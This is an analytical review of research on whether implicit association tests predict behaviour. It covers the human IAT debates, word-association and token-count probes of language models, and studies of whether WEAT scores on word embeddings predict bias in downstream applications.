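Even a perfectly reliable test can predict badly if it measures an attitude that has little to do with the behavior. Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein argued in 1977 that attitudes predict behavior to the extent that the measure of the attitude corresponds to the measure of the behavior. A manager's general warmth toward Black people is a poor guide to whether she will invite one Black accountant to an interview. Her view of hiring Black accountants at her own firm should be a better guide, because it matches the decision in group, action and setting. Gawronski (2019) applies the same principle to the low correlations between implicit and explicit measures, which rise when both measures are about the same thing.

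Kurdi and colleagues tested the principle by having coders rate how closely each IAT matched the behavior in its study. Some matches were close, such as implicit identification with science and plans to enroll in mathematics classes. Others were remote, such as implicit racial attitudes and smoking. The predicted correlation between IAT and behavior rose from 0.05 at the tenth percentile of these ratings to 0.14 at the ninetieth. But this effect did not hold up under blind coding, where the slope was only a third as steep. For explicit measures, higher blind ratings clearly predicted higher correlations. The principle is therefore well supported for questionnaires, but for the IAT it is a reasonable idea with weak evidence.

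The IAT score compares two groups, while many studies record behavior toward only one. A person who likes both groups but likes white people a little more can get the same score as a person who is indifferent to white people and mildly dislikes Black people. These two people may treat a Black applicant quite differently.

A score that compares two attitudes can be a weak predictor of behavior that depends on only one of them. Let *W* and *B* be a person's warmth toward white and Black people. Suppose that they vary equally and independently, and that the IAT measures *W* − *B* without error. Ignoring sign, the score then correlates with *B* at 1/√2, or 0.71. If a behavior depends only on *B* and correlates with it at 0.20, it will correlate with the score at 0.14.

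The averages in the meta-analysis fit this account. When researchers scored behavior as a difference between two groups, the average correlation was 0.13, compared with 0.09 for behavior toward the stigmatized group alone. The two averages come from different studies, though, so another difference between the studies could explain the gap.

A test might also need to allow about as much thought as the behavior it is used to predict. Many theories hold that the IAT, which demands fast responses, should predict spontaneous acts such as eye contact, while questionnaires should predict deliberate choices. Kurdi and colleagues found this pattern only for questionnaires and other explicit measures. The predicted correlation between these measures and behavior rose from 0.01 for the least controllable behaviors to 0.16 for the most controllable, while the IAT predicted both kinds about equally.

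Gawronski and colleagues think that noise hides the expected link between IAT scores and spontaneous behavior. Studies of spontaneous behavior often record one act, whereas studies of deliberate behavior tend to average several, so the behavior the IAT should predict best is also measured less reliably. The researchers cite an earlier meta-analysis that found the expected pattern when it compared both kinds of behavior within the same study. This is a good explanation, but few of those studies were preregistered, so it needs a new test.

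### People or places

An individual's IAT score changes a lot from one test to the next, but the average for a campus or county barely changes. *The Bias of Crowds* (2017), by Keith Payne, Heidi Vuletich and Kristjen Lundberg, proposes that a score reflects which ideas come easily to mind at that moment, which depends largely on the person's surroundings. On this account, one person's score is mostly noise, but averaging many people's scores reduces the noise and shows how strongly a place brings a stereotype to mind.

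The campus evidence comes from an experiment at 18 universities. Between the first test and the follow-up, individual scores correlated at only 0.25, but campus averages correlated at 0.72. When the researchers shuffled students into random groups, the correlation for group averages fell to the individual level, so the higher figure reflected real differences between campuses and not averaging alone.

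Regional averages also correlate with important outcomes. Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg (2021) cite links with racial disparities in health, school discipline and police use of force in *Critique of the Bias-of-Crowds Model Simply Restates the Model*. Payne's slides for the National Academies' *Implicit bias reflects systemic racism* give correlations between implicit bias today and the share of the population enslaved in 1860 of 0.37 across counties and 0.64 across states. Nobody alive today experienced slavery, so it makes sense to look for the explanation in lasting features of these places. Poverty, segregation and limited social mobility partly account for the link.

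Paul Connor and Ellen Evers replied in *The Bias of Individuals (in Crowds)* (2020) that implicit bias is probably a property of individuals that is measured with a lot of error. If people are slightly more biased in some places than in others, averaging scores within each place will cancel the errors and reveal the difference.

Campus averages can be stable even when campuses differ very little, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a student's campus accounts for 2% of the variance in scores, lasting differences between students on the same campus account for 23%, and the remaining 75% is noise. The retest correlation for individual scores is then 0.02 + 0.23, or 0.25. If 100 students on each campus take the test twice, averaging their scores leaves the campus share intact but divides the other two by 100. The retest correlation of the campus averages is therefore (0.02 + 0.0023)/(0.02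 + 0.0098), or 0.75. Both correlations are close to the real ones, even though campus explains almost nothing about any given student's score.

Connor and Evers made the point using days of the week. On the Project Implicit website, average bias was highest on Sundays and lowest on Fridays. The weekday averages had a retest correlation of 0.95, but the day accounted for only about 0.01% of the variance in individual scores, compared with 6% for a person's previous score. They thought it would be strange to conclude from the stable averages that implicit bias is mainly a property of weekdays.

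Payne and colleagues accept the arithmetic and say it was their own argument. They meant only that averages for situations are more reliable and predict more, not that situations account for more of the variance than people do. They add that if discrimination really were more common on Sundays, a measure that predicted this would be worth having.

Researchers still disagree about why some people score consistently high. Connor and Evers simulated removing the highest scorers from high-bias campuses and the lowest scorers from low-bias ones. The campus averages became less stable, which they took as evidence that the stability had come from individuals. Payne and colleagues answer that some students may walk past a Confederate monument every day. It would keep their scores consistently high, and removing those students from the data would also remove the monument's effect. Data on people who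 stay in one place can't settle this. Following people as they move between high-bias and low-bias places would be a better test.

Averaging eight tests gave a reliability of 0.89, which suggests that people do differ in lasting ways. But Gawronski and colleagues also cite work in which retest correlations rose when the test included a relevant background context. People may therefore differ consistently within one setting but rank in a different order in another.

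The two camps give forecasters much the same advice, which is that a strong correlation across counties doesn't make one person's score a better guide to what that person will do. A county's average score may help predict how many people its police will shoot, but it can't identify which officers will shoot them.

### Does changing the association change the behavior?

If associations cause discrimination, weakening them should reduce it. Forscher, Lai and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures*, pooled 492 randomized experiments with 87,418 participants. The experimenters tried many methods, such as showing people admired Black figures and disliked white ones, or giving them the goal of responding without bias. Because the experiments compared different pairs of methods, the team used network meta-analysis, which can also compare two methods indirectly,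 through a third that both were tested against.

Methods that directly countered an association lowered implicit scores by 0.23 standard deviations but changed behavior by only 0.10. Methods that threatened people's sense of themselves changed behavior by 0.39 but left implicit scores roughly unchanged. The team then tested whether the methods changed behavior by changing implicit scores. They found no evidence of this in the 63 samples with suitable data, either overall or in a subset of studies.

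The failure to find mediation is a serious problem for training programs that promise to reduce discrimination by reducing implicit bias, but it is weaker evidence that associations have no effect on behavior. Suppose the whole correlation between implicit scores and behavior in these experiments, 0.09, were causal. Lowering scores by 0.23 standard deviations should then reduce biased behavior by about 0.02 standard deviations, or about 0.04 after correcting for a test reliability of 0.50. The failure to find mediation is therefore stronger evidence against a large causal effect than against a small one. Most of the experiments were also brief, and only 17 of the 571 samples received a procedure that lasted more than one session.

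Gawronski and colleagues object to the inference. They argue that an IAT response is itself a behavior, and that we shouldn't expect one behavior to cause another just because both reflect the same attitude. Some of the pooled experiments changed people's scores without changing their attitudes, by instructing them to fake their responses, much as holding an ice cube against a thermometer lowers the reading without cooling the room. A procedure can also change something that affects the score, such as the ability to override a first impulse, but has no bearing on the behavior in question.

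The objection is sound, but it also creates a problem for the IAT's defenders. If scores can fall without attitudes weakening, then lower scores after a program don't show that it changed anything else. Forscher and colleagues list measurement error and badly matched behaviors among the possible explanations, and they don't claim to have proved that associations have no effect.

Implicit scores could still predict behavior without causing it. Forscher and colleagues compare them to life expectancy, which helps forecast other facts about a population.

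### Personal attitudes and cultural knowledge

The most radical explanation Forscher and colleagues consider is that associations are a "scar" left by ideas that often occur together in a person's environment. Someone who grows up with films that cast Black men as criminals may link the two quickly, whether or not they believe the stereotype. On this view, the IAT partly measures what people know about their culture. Two people could get the same score, one because he believes the stereotype and the other because she has often heard it, even though she rejects it. If only people like him discriminate, the correlation between score and behavior will be low even with perfect measurement.

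This would help explain why children show as much implicit bias as adults and why averages follow local history. But cultural knowledge can't fully explain IAT scores, because they also correlate with people's own stated attitudes, at 0.69 after correction in a model that Schimmack reanalyzed. Forscher and colleagues also concede that the scar account doesn't explain why scores predict behavior less well in people with more working memory. That finding makes more sense if associations push people toward an act and some people are better able to resist.

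People evidently have some access to the associations that an IAT measures, but this doesn't reveal whether they endorse them. Gawronski describes experiments in which participants predicted their results on IATs about several social groups. Their predictions matched the pattern of their actual scores well, with a typical correlation of about 0.65, whether the experimenters described the test as measuring "true beliefs" or "cultural associations".

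Michael Olson and Russell Fazio tried to separate personal belief from cultural environment by designing a personalized IAT, which replaces "pleasant" and "unpleasant" with "I like" and "I don't like". Kurdi and colleagues averaged its results with those of several other variants, so their findings don't show whether it predicts discrimination better than the standard IAT. *Local Legislation is Associated With Regional Transgender Attitudes* acknowledges that fully separating belief from environment may be impossible.

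### Questions for a new probe

Anyone who claims that a new association probe predicts behavior should be able to answer the questions that have troubled the IAT:

1. How repeatable are the probe and the decision? A language model can take a test hundreds of times at little cost, so evaluators needn't guess. But they should also vary the wording and order, since a model may repeat an answer exactly and then reverse it when the prompt changes slightly.
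2. Do the cases differ by more than noise? If every model gives the most stereotyped answer possible, the probe has found a bias but can't rank the models.
3. Does the decision involve the same groups and attribute as the probe, and does it compare two people or judge one? Someone who hasn't seen the results should rate the match.
4. Is each case a response, a stereotype or a whole model, and does the forecast concern the same kind of case?
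5. When a developer lowers the score, do the decisions change too, or only the answers to the probe?
6. Would a model that can recite a stereotype, but doesn't use it when judging people, get the same score as one that does?

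## How are association tests given to language models, and what do they measure?

The Word Association Test needs only a prompt and a reply, so researchers can give it to any chatbot, even one whose inner workings are secret. Bai and colleagues adapted it from IATs that psychologists had used on people. In one version, the model receives two names, such as Julia and Ben, and a list of words, half about weddings and family and half about offices and work. The model must choose one of the names to write after each word. The prompt doesn't mention gender or ask for an opinion.

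The order of the names and words changes at random from one prompt to the next, so a model that always picks the first name, or alternates between the two, will have an average score close to zero.

### Two versions of the score

A score of 1 means that every word went to the name the stereotype predicts, and −1 means that every word went to the other name. At 0, the model leans neither way. GPT-4's list of "black" and "white" words, described earlier, scores 1. For a milder case, Bai and colleagues suppose that Julia gets three of seven wedding words and Ben gets six of seven office words:

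| | Wedding words | Office words | All words received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Julia | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Ben | 4 | 6 | 10 |

They add Julia's share of the wedding words to Ben's share of the office words and subtract 1, which gives 3/7 + 6/7 − 1 = 0.29. But the formula printed in their paper divides by the number of words each name received. Three of Julia's four words are about weddings and six of Ben's ten are about offices, so it gives 3/4 + 6/10 − 1 = 0.35.

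The two versions always have the same sign, but the printed one is larger whenever the model uses one name more than the other. If each category has *n* words and the model gives one of the names to *k* of the 2*n* words, the printed score is *n*²/[*k*(2*n* − *k*)] times the other. That factor is 1.2 in the example, but it can be much larger. Suppose a model writes "Julia" after every word except one office word. Dividing by category size gives 7/7 + 1/7 − 1 = 0.14, while the printed formula gives 7/13 + 1/1 − 1 = 0.54. This model mostly writes "Julia" whatever the word, so the lower score describes it better.

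Most later studies divide by category size. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* defines the score this way. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) uses five adjectives on each side, so the fractions in its worked example are fifths. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the number of opposite pairings from the number of stereotyped ones and divides by the total. For Julia and Ben, this gives (9 − 5)/14, which is again 0.29.

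*Investigating Implicit Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) is an exception. It covers more than 50 models and uses the formula as printed, but keeps only the direction of each score. The choice of formula therefore makes no difference, but a slight bias counts as much as a complete one.

### What the test found

Bai and colleagues tested eight models: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus from Anthropic, and four open models based on Meta's Llama. They tested each model on 21 stereotypes taken from human IATs. Nine were about race, four about gender, three about religion and five about health, a category that included age and body weight. Each model received 200 prompts per stereotype, for a total of 33,600 prompts across all models.

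The average bias was significant for 19 of the 21 stereotypes. It was strongest for race, followed by gender, health and religion. The models readily paired "black" with negative words, guilt and weapons, and they linked women with home, the humanities and powerlessness. In one typical reply, GPT-4 assigned five of seven science subjects to "boy" and five of seven humanities subjects to "girl", for a score of 0.43.

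The count of 19 includes sexual orientation, even though the models favored gay people there. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* reports 15 stereotypes with significant bias in the expected direction. The overall significance test has a *t* statistic of 76 mostly because there were so many prompts. The average score was only about 0.4 standard deviations above zero.

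Larger models tended to score higher. The two smallest, Alpaca-7B and Llama2Chat-7B, showed significantly less bias than the rest. Bai and colleagues suggest that training models to follow human values may have erased some associations from small models but not from larger ones. A simpler possibility is that small models have learned the stereotypes less well or are worse at sorting words. Size doesn't reliably predict the score, though. Among the newer models that Oldenhof and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 scored highest, but the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 outscored the 27-billion-parameter version.

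Later models still show the bias. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* retested the 15 of 21 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias before. Without step-by-step reasoning, which lowers some models' scores, GPT-4.1 averaged 0.41, Llama 3.3 0.46, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.52 and Claude Opus 4.1 0.59. Because of how the stereotypes were selected, these averages would probably be lower across all 21.

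### Other ways to probe an association

Some probes use a model's probabilities instead of its written answer. The survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* describes templates such as "[blank] is a nurse", which researchers score by how often the model fills the gap with a woman's name or by the probability it assigns to one. Probabilities can reveal a mild preference, such as 60% to 40%, that a single written answer would hide, but many developers don't give outsiders access to them. Older tests measured the distances between words' embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent their meanings, and outsiders often can't access those either.

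*A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (Abramski, Rossetti and Stella, 2025) uses free association instead of a choice between two groups. The model produces words in response to many cues, and each cue is linked to its responses in a network. A simulation on this network then mimics priming, the effect by which hearing one word makes related words come to mind more easily. Activation starts at one word and spreads along the links, and the amount that reaches another word measures the association between them. People can do the same free-association task, so the method puts people and models on a common scale, whereas the Word Association Test and the IAT use different scales.

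Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, looked for a counterpart to the IAT's response times. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so the researchers measured the length of this text in tokens (words or parts of words). They told a model to sort men's names under "career" and women's names under "family", then gave it a name such as Steve. In the other condition, they reversed the rule. If the reversed rule conflicts with what the model has learned, the model should need more tokens to apply it.

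The study covered ten such tests on five models, with 20 wordings of the sorting question. Four of the models used more tokens under the counter-stereotypical rule in most of the tests, and OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the same pattern for flowers and insects, but the reverse for race and gender. It also refused 21% of the requests, and the abbreviation "IAT" appeared 1,672 times in its reasoning.

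Extra tokens don't necessarily indicate an association, because a model might also write more when reasoning about whether an instruction is offensive. Lee and Lai excluded refusals, which were longer than other replies. They also found the extra tokens in models whose reasoning rarely mentioned bias, so reasoning about offensiveness can't easily explain all of them.

It is also unclear how well token counts stand in for response times. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found that when models looked for the best explanation for some evidence, they used more tokens on the items that took people longer, even after the researchers adjusted for item length. But *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no general match when people and models judged invented words; the only reliable correlation was 0.28, for one model in one experiment. Token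 counts may therefore track human effort on only some tasks, and neither study tested social stereotypes.

### When people take the models' test

In the Word Association Test, the model writes its choice with no deadline, as a person might on a questionnaire. The test is indirect because it includes no questions about the model's attitude toward a group, but that doesn't make the answers automatic.

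To see what the format measures in people, Oldenhof and colleagues gave the same kind of test to 40 native Dutch speakers. The test was on Straattaal, a street language that mixes Dutch with words from Sranan, Moroccan languages, Papiamento and English. Participants assigned each of six Straattaal words and their standard Dutch equivalents to one of two names, such as Mohamed or Thomas. Each person did this four times, with men's names and women's names, and with and without labels for the two language varieties and social groups.

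The average score was 0.84. In 100 of the 160 completed tests, participants assigned every Straattaal word to the name that suggested a migration background and every standard Dutch word to the other name. The researchers conclude that many probably noticed the two kinds of words and applied one rule to the whole list. They therefore regard the test, at least in this design, as an indirect measure of explicit attitudes.

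A rough calculation supports the idea that some people followed a deliberate rule. An average of 0.84 means that 92% of the pairings were stereotyped. If people had judged each word independently, with a 92% chance of a stereotyped pairing, all twelve pairings would have been stereotyped in 0.92¹², or 37%, of the tests, which is about 59 of the 160. The actual number was 100. However, differences between people would also produce extra perfect scores, since some may associate Straattaal with migrants so strongly that they would pair every word the same way without following a rule. Timing the answers, or asking people how they chose, would be a better test.

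Bai and colleagues write that people associate "black" with negative words less extremely than GPT-4 does, although they also warn against comparing the two tests directly. The warning is right, because an IAT score depends on small differences in speed, while a word list forces a choice between two options. When people in the experiment had to make that kind of choice, most of their tests came out as one-sided as GPT-4's list. However, straattaal's link with migrants is less sensitive than a link between race and badness, so people might answer a race version more cautiously.

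### Knowing a stereotype or relying on it

The main objection to the test is that a model's sorting of the words may only reflect knowledge of a stereotype. The prompt offers two groups and two obvious kinds of word, with no way to answer "neither", so matching each kind of word to a group is a natural way to complete the task. The IAT has the same problem, since a person who rejects the stereotype could get the same score as one who believes it.

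Before the word-list experiment in the Straattaal study, a separate group of 83 people took an ordinary IAT and rated the two varieties directly. Straattaal speakers and non-speakers associated the variety with migrants about equally strongly, but speakers rated it more favorably than non-speakers did, by about 21 points on a difference score between two 100-point ratings. The comparison included only 20 speakers, so it could have missed a modest difference in association. Still, someone can associate Straattaal with migrants because they know it emerged among migrant communities, without thinking less of the people who speak it.

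Some scores may reflect word meanings that have nothing to do with people. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* points out that "dark", "light", "fat" and "thin" have common meanings unrelated to social groups, and that these meanings have positive or negative overtones. "Black" and "white" could raise the same problem when the other words are pleasant or unpleasant. This might help explain why Bai and colleagues found a stronger bias for those color words than for African American names. Another possible reason is that the names they used were weak cues of race. One was Johnson, a surname that many white Americans share.

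Bai and colleagues reply to part of the objection by using "implicit", as Greenwald and colleagues do, to mean only that the measurement is indirect. They say this implies nothing about conscious or unconscious states. This is a good answer to critics who think the test requires models to have an unconscious. It also claims less than *Implicit Bias in LLMs*, which calls the bias of models "unconscious" and "automatic". But this definition doesn't settle whether the model relies on the association in tasks other than sorting words.

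They also say that a score of zero isn't necessarily desirable, because a model with no such associations might be unable to recognize a stereotype. This is sensible, but it implies that the score partly measures knowledge a fair model should have. If so, a developer can't treat a high score as a defect without further evidence.

A defender of the test can point out that nobody asked the models to reproduce a stereotype. They could have split the words evenly, but they gave stereotyped answers despite training meant to prevent biased replies. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) designed the test to bypass that training, according to an earlier version of *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*. The models refused none of the word lists but about a fifth of the related decision tasks. A stereotype that appears in a task that doesn't prompt a refusal might well appear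 in a routine decision too.

Asking a model to judge its own answers doesn't show how it would treat an applicant. Lee and Lai describe an experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 completed sentences such as "X are nurses as Y are surgeons" in stereotyped ways and then labeled those completions "wrong". When Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 to check its own answers for bias, it mostly failed to identify any. So a model may produce stereotypes whether or not it labels them as biased when asked. The association score is best read as evidence that an association is available to the model. Only a separate measure of the model's decisions can show whether it uses that association.

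### Repeatability and wording

An average over many replies measures a model much more precisely than a single reply does. In the Straattaal study, Gemma 3 12B had a mean score of 0.48, with a standard deviation of 0.47 between prompts, so one prompt could easily have suggested no bias or a nearly perfect stereotype. The reported statistics imply close to a thousand usable replies, which gives the mean a 95% margin of error of about 0.03.

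The results also seem fairly stable when settings change. Bai and colleagues ran a small evaluation in the winter of 2023–24 and repeated it on a larger scale that spring. In pilot tests by Oldenhof and colleagues, most models answered consistently at different temperatures, a setting that controls how much replies vary at random.

Averaging doesn't remove the effect of wording, and a model's score can depend heavily on a choice that its evaluator might consider a detail. When the Straattaal prompts named the language varieties and ethnic groups instead of leaving the model to infer them, scores rose by an average of 0.36, more than a third of the distance from no bias to the maximum. The same labels made no difference to the people who took the test. The German dialect study also found stronger associations when the prompt named the dialect than when it only gave examples of it.

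The assumed speaker also affects the score. Models scored lowest when told to answer as someone who uses Straattaal, and highest when told to answer as someone who doesn't. This fits the view that a model can draw on different sets of associations, and it makes it harder to say which score reflects the model's own associations.

*Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* varies the wording by choosing at random among three templates from Bai and colleagues. This stops one odd phrase from determining the result, but if researchers report only the average, readers can't see how much the results differ between templates. In that study, the direction of the bias was mostly the same in every language tested. *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025) translates both the word lists and the prompt into five languages. Translation is a demanding check because a word's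 closest equivalent may have different connotations.

### Agreement with other tests of bias

Many psychologists believe that the IAT and questionnaires measure separate things in people. If the Word Association Test and direct questions also measured separate things in models, their results should differ. In the Straattaal study, people's IAT scores correlated with their direct ratings at 0.19, which was not statistically significant. For the models, word-association scores correlated with direct ratings at 0.58 when the prompts had no labels. The correlation was higher with labels, but the paper reports it as 0.67 in one place and 0.73 in another.

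Oldenhof and colleagues suggest that the two tests may draw on the same learned associations in a model. If so, "implicit" and "explicit" describe two ways of asking about the same associations. But the evidence is thin because it comes from only seven models, each tested under three sets of instructions. It also concerns an uncontroversial association. The two tests may agree less on race and gender, where models often give egalitarian answers to direct questions and stereotyped answers to word lists.

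Agreement also depends on whether scores are compared by prompt or by stereotype. Bai and colleagues compared GPT-4's word-association scores with scores from OpenAI's embeddings and found a correlation of 0.36 across individual prompts. The correlation was 0.72 across stereotypes, after averaging had removed much of the noise.

The largest comparison of benchmarks gives little reason to assume that different bias tests will agree. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected results from 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks meant to measure bias often ranked the models in unrelated or opposite orders. The researchers left out the Word Association Test because it lacked a license, so their results don't show how well it agrees with the other bias tests.

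The ambiguous questions that GPT-4 answered so well came from a benchmark called BBQ. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ tracks scores on reasoning benchmarks more closely than scores on other bias benchmarks. A model can answer such questions correctly by detecting that they lack the necessary information. GPT-4's high score may therefore reflect careful reading more than an absence of prejudice, which makes the contrast with its stereotyped word lists less surprising.

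Desai and colleagues also compared scores for race and gender bias. Race and gender scores from the same benchmark agreed more closely than scores for the same kind of bias from different benchmarks, so the design of a test influenced the rankings more than the group it was about. Likewise, if researchers validate an association probe against a decision task that uses the same names, words and forced choice, the two may correlate partly because they share a format.

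## Did tests of word embeddings predict bias in applications?

Researchers began debating whether association probes predict behavior before ChatGPT existed. The probes of that time examined word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. A program creates these lists by recording which words appear near each other in a huge amount of text, so words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings, came from about 840 billion words of web text and gives each of 2.2 million words a list of 300 numbers. Engineers built ready-made embeddings into many applications, so a stereotype in one set could in principle spread to every application that used it.

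### An association test for embeddings

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, adapted the IAT into the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). In place of response times it uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two words' lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The researcher chooses two sets of target words, *X* and *Y*, and two sets of attribute words, *A* and *B*. Each target word *w* gets a score:

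*s*(*w*) = mean similarity of *w* to the words in *A* − mean similarity of *w* to the words in *B*

The test then compares the two sets of target words:

effect size = (mean *s* in *X* − mean *s* in *Y*) / standard deviation of *s* across all target words

Here is an invented example, in which *X* is two technical jobs, *Y* is two other jobs, *A* is a set of male words and *B* a set of female words:

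| Target word | Similarity to male words | Similarity to female words | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| programmer | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| engineer | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| librarian | 0.25 | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| nurse | 0.20 | 0.35 | −0.15 |

The technical jobs have an average *s* of 0.10, and the others average −0.10. The standard deviation is 0.112, so the effect size is 0.20/0.112, or 1.79, close to the maximum of 2. If every *s* were a tenth as large, the effect size would still be 1.79, because the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor. A large effect size therefore means that the two sets of words separate cleanly, even if the gap between them is small.

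Caliskan and colleagues reproduced every human stereotype they tried. European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were (effect size 1.41), and men's names were closer to career words than women's names were (effect size 1.81). They warn against comparing these figures with human results, because the "subjects" in their test are words rather than people. An earlier draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), likens the test to an IAT averaged over a population, because an embedding blends the writing of many people.

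The embeddings also matched some facts about the world. Across 50 occupations, the association of an occupation's name with women correlated at 0.90 with the share of American workers in that job who were women. In a well-known experiment, employers were 50% more likely to invite applicants with European American names to an interview than applicants with African American names and identical résumés. In the embeddings, the European American names were closer to pleasant words, with effect sizes of 1.50 and 1.28 for two word lists. This comparison did not test whether embeddings predict discrimination, because no software made a hiring decision and, as the 2016 draft makes clear, the researchers assumed that closeness to pleasant words corresponds to an interview invitation.

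### Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues test the assumption

Other researchers soon used WEAT to check whether they had removed bias from embeddings. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) counted 34 conference papers since January 2020 that relied on WEAT or a version for sentences. They knew of no research confirming that a lower score makes an application fairer.

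In this literature, an intrinsic metric measures bias inside the embedding or model, while an extrinsic metric measures bias in a task, such as a difference in error rates between men and women. Abramski and colleagues point out that this differs from the distinction between implicit and explicit bias, which concerns how openly a bias shows. The Word Association Test, for example, is implicit, but it examines what a model writes rather than its internal representations.

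Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues needed many embeddings with different amounts of bias to compute a correlation. They trained embeddings with two common programs, word2vec and fastText, and changed the bias in two ways. The first was to remove some stereotyped sentences, such as "She was a talented housekeeper", from the training text to lower the bias, or some counter-stereotyped ones to raise it. The second was to adjust finished embeddings by moving "she" away from "housekeeper" and toward "analyst", or the reverse. They avoided popular methods that leave each word's neighbors in place, since these might improve the WEAT score without changing anything an application uses.

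They then built software on each embedding. One system did coreference resolution, which means working out whom a pronoun refers to. They tested it on WinoBias, a set of sentences that mention two occupations and a pronoun. A biased system makes more mistakes on these sentences when the correct answer goes against a stereotype. The other systems detected hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. For each system, the researchers compared precision (the share of its positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it finds) between groups or between types of sentence.

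Across hundreds of trained models, no correlation between WEAT scores and bias in applications held in every setting. The clearest was a moderate positive correlation for pronouns, but only with word2vec. For English hate speech, the gap in recall rose with the WEAT score when researchers had edited the finished embeddings but fell when they had edited the training text, so the combined data showed no trend. The combined Spanish data showed no positive correlation for bias against women or migrants.

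Even the direction of a bias could depend on which program produced the embeddings. Filters built on unedited fastText embeddings were 10 points more precise for hate speech against men than for hate speech against women, while filters built on unedited word2vec embeddings were 4 points less precise for hate speech against men.

The researchers offer two explanations for the pattern. First, WEAT and WinoBias both use words for careers, so the pronoun task matched the test most closely. Second, fastText builds a word partly from fragments it shares with other words, such as the "child" in "childish", so editing one word has side effects that are hard to predict. The researchers advise engineers to test applications directly.

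### Were the test and the task about the same bias?

One of the WEAT word lists links men with math and women with the arts, while WinoBias is about doctors and secretaries. Both concern gender, but an embedding could hold one stereotype more strongly than the other. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, therefore repeated the English experiments with words taken from each task's own data. For pronouns, they used the stereotyped jobs in WinoBias together with "he", "him", "she" and "her". For hate speech, they picked words typical of hateful tweets and of each group. They made 45 embeddings with varying amounts of bias and found these rank correlations:

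| Words in the WEAT | Pronoun task | Hate speech detection |
|---|---|---|
| Original lists | −0.22 to 0.11 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Words taken from the task | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.23 to 0.33 |

For pronouns, matching the words made a useless test very good. The original lists now failed even with word2vec, which cast doubt on the one encouraging result from 2020.

However, Katô and Miyao used the WinoBias words to edit the embeddings as well as to test them. For the original lists, they edited words about careers, math, science and the arts. Moving "physician" toward "she" should directly help a system connect the two words, while moving "algebra" may do little. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the editing rather than from better measurement. Scoring the same embeddings with both lists would separate these effects.

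Using matched words did not make WEAT predict bias in hate speech detection. Katô and Miyao suggest that this is because a hateful word alone doesn't make a tweet hateful, so a filter has to consider the rest of the sentence. In WinoBias, by contrast, the system decides which job goes with which pronoun, which is almost what WEAT measures. Katô and Miyao say they could not confirm this explanation.

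Where the correlations were high, WEAT ranked embeddings well by their bias on the pronoun test, but it could not replace that test. When the WEAT score was zero, systems still scored about 0.1 higher on stereotyped sentences than on counter-stereotyped ones, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. A developer who took a WEAT score of zero to mean no bias would have missed this difference.

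Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Choose Your Lenses*, had already shown that how well an intrinsic metric predicts biased behavior can depend heavily on the data used to measure it. They used models that predict a person's occupation from a short biography, trained on data that researchers had balanced or stripped of gendered words in various ways. Their intrinsic metric was how easily one can extract gender from a model's internal representations. When they measured this on the same biographies as the task, it accounted for 57% of the variance in one measure of biased predictions (*r*² = 0.567, a correlation of about 0.75). When they measured it on WinoBias sentences instead, keeping the models and task the same, it accounted for 2.5%.

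The measure of behavior can be just as unreliable. Orgad and Belinkov compared the gender gap in precision for each profession with the share of women in that profession's training data. The correlation was 0.71 on the original test set, but −0.80 or −0.89 after they balanced the number of men and women in each profession. A probe that predicted the gap well on one test set would probably predict it in the wrong direction on the other.

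By then the field was moving from fixed embeddings to models such as BERT, in which a word's representation depends on its sentence, so researchers had more choices to make when measuring bias. Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, found that bias metrics for these models often gave conflicting results, and that the results depended heavily on the sentence templates, the word lists and how the representation was extracted. They recommended testing fairness in the tasks the models are used for and avoiding metrics based on embeddings.

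### Does bias from pretraining survive?

Developers first pretrain a language model on a large body of general text. They or their customers may then fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of a particular task. If stereotypes from pretraining persist through fine-tuning, everyone who later builds on the model could learn about them from a probe of the original.

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested this with RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. They fine-tuned it to identify occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies and to spot toxic comments on Wikipedia. To probe it for occupational stereotypes, they compared the probabilities it gave to "he" and "she" in short sentences about each job. For the toxicity task, they measured how negative its predicted words were after terms for 50 social groups.

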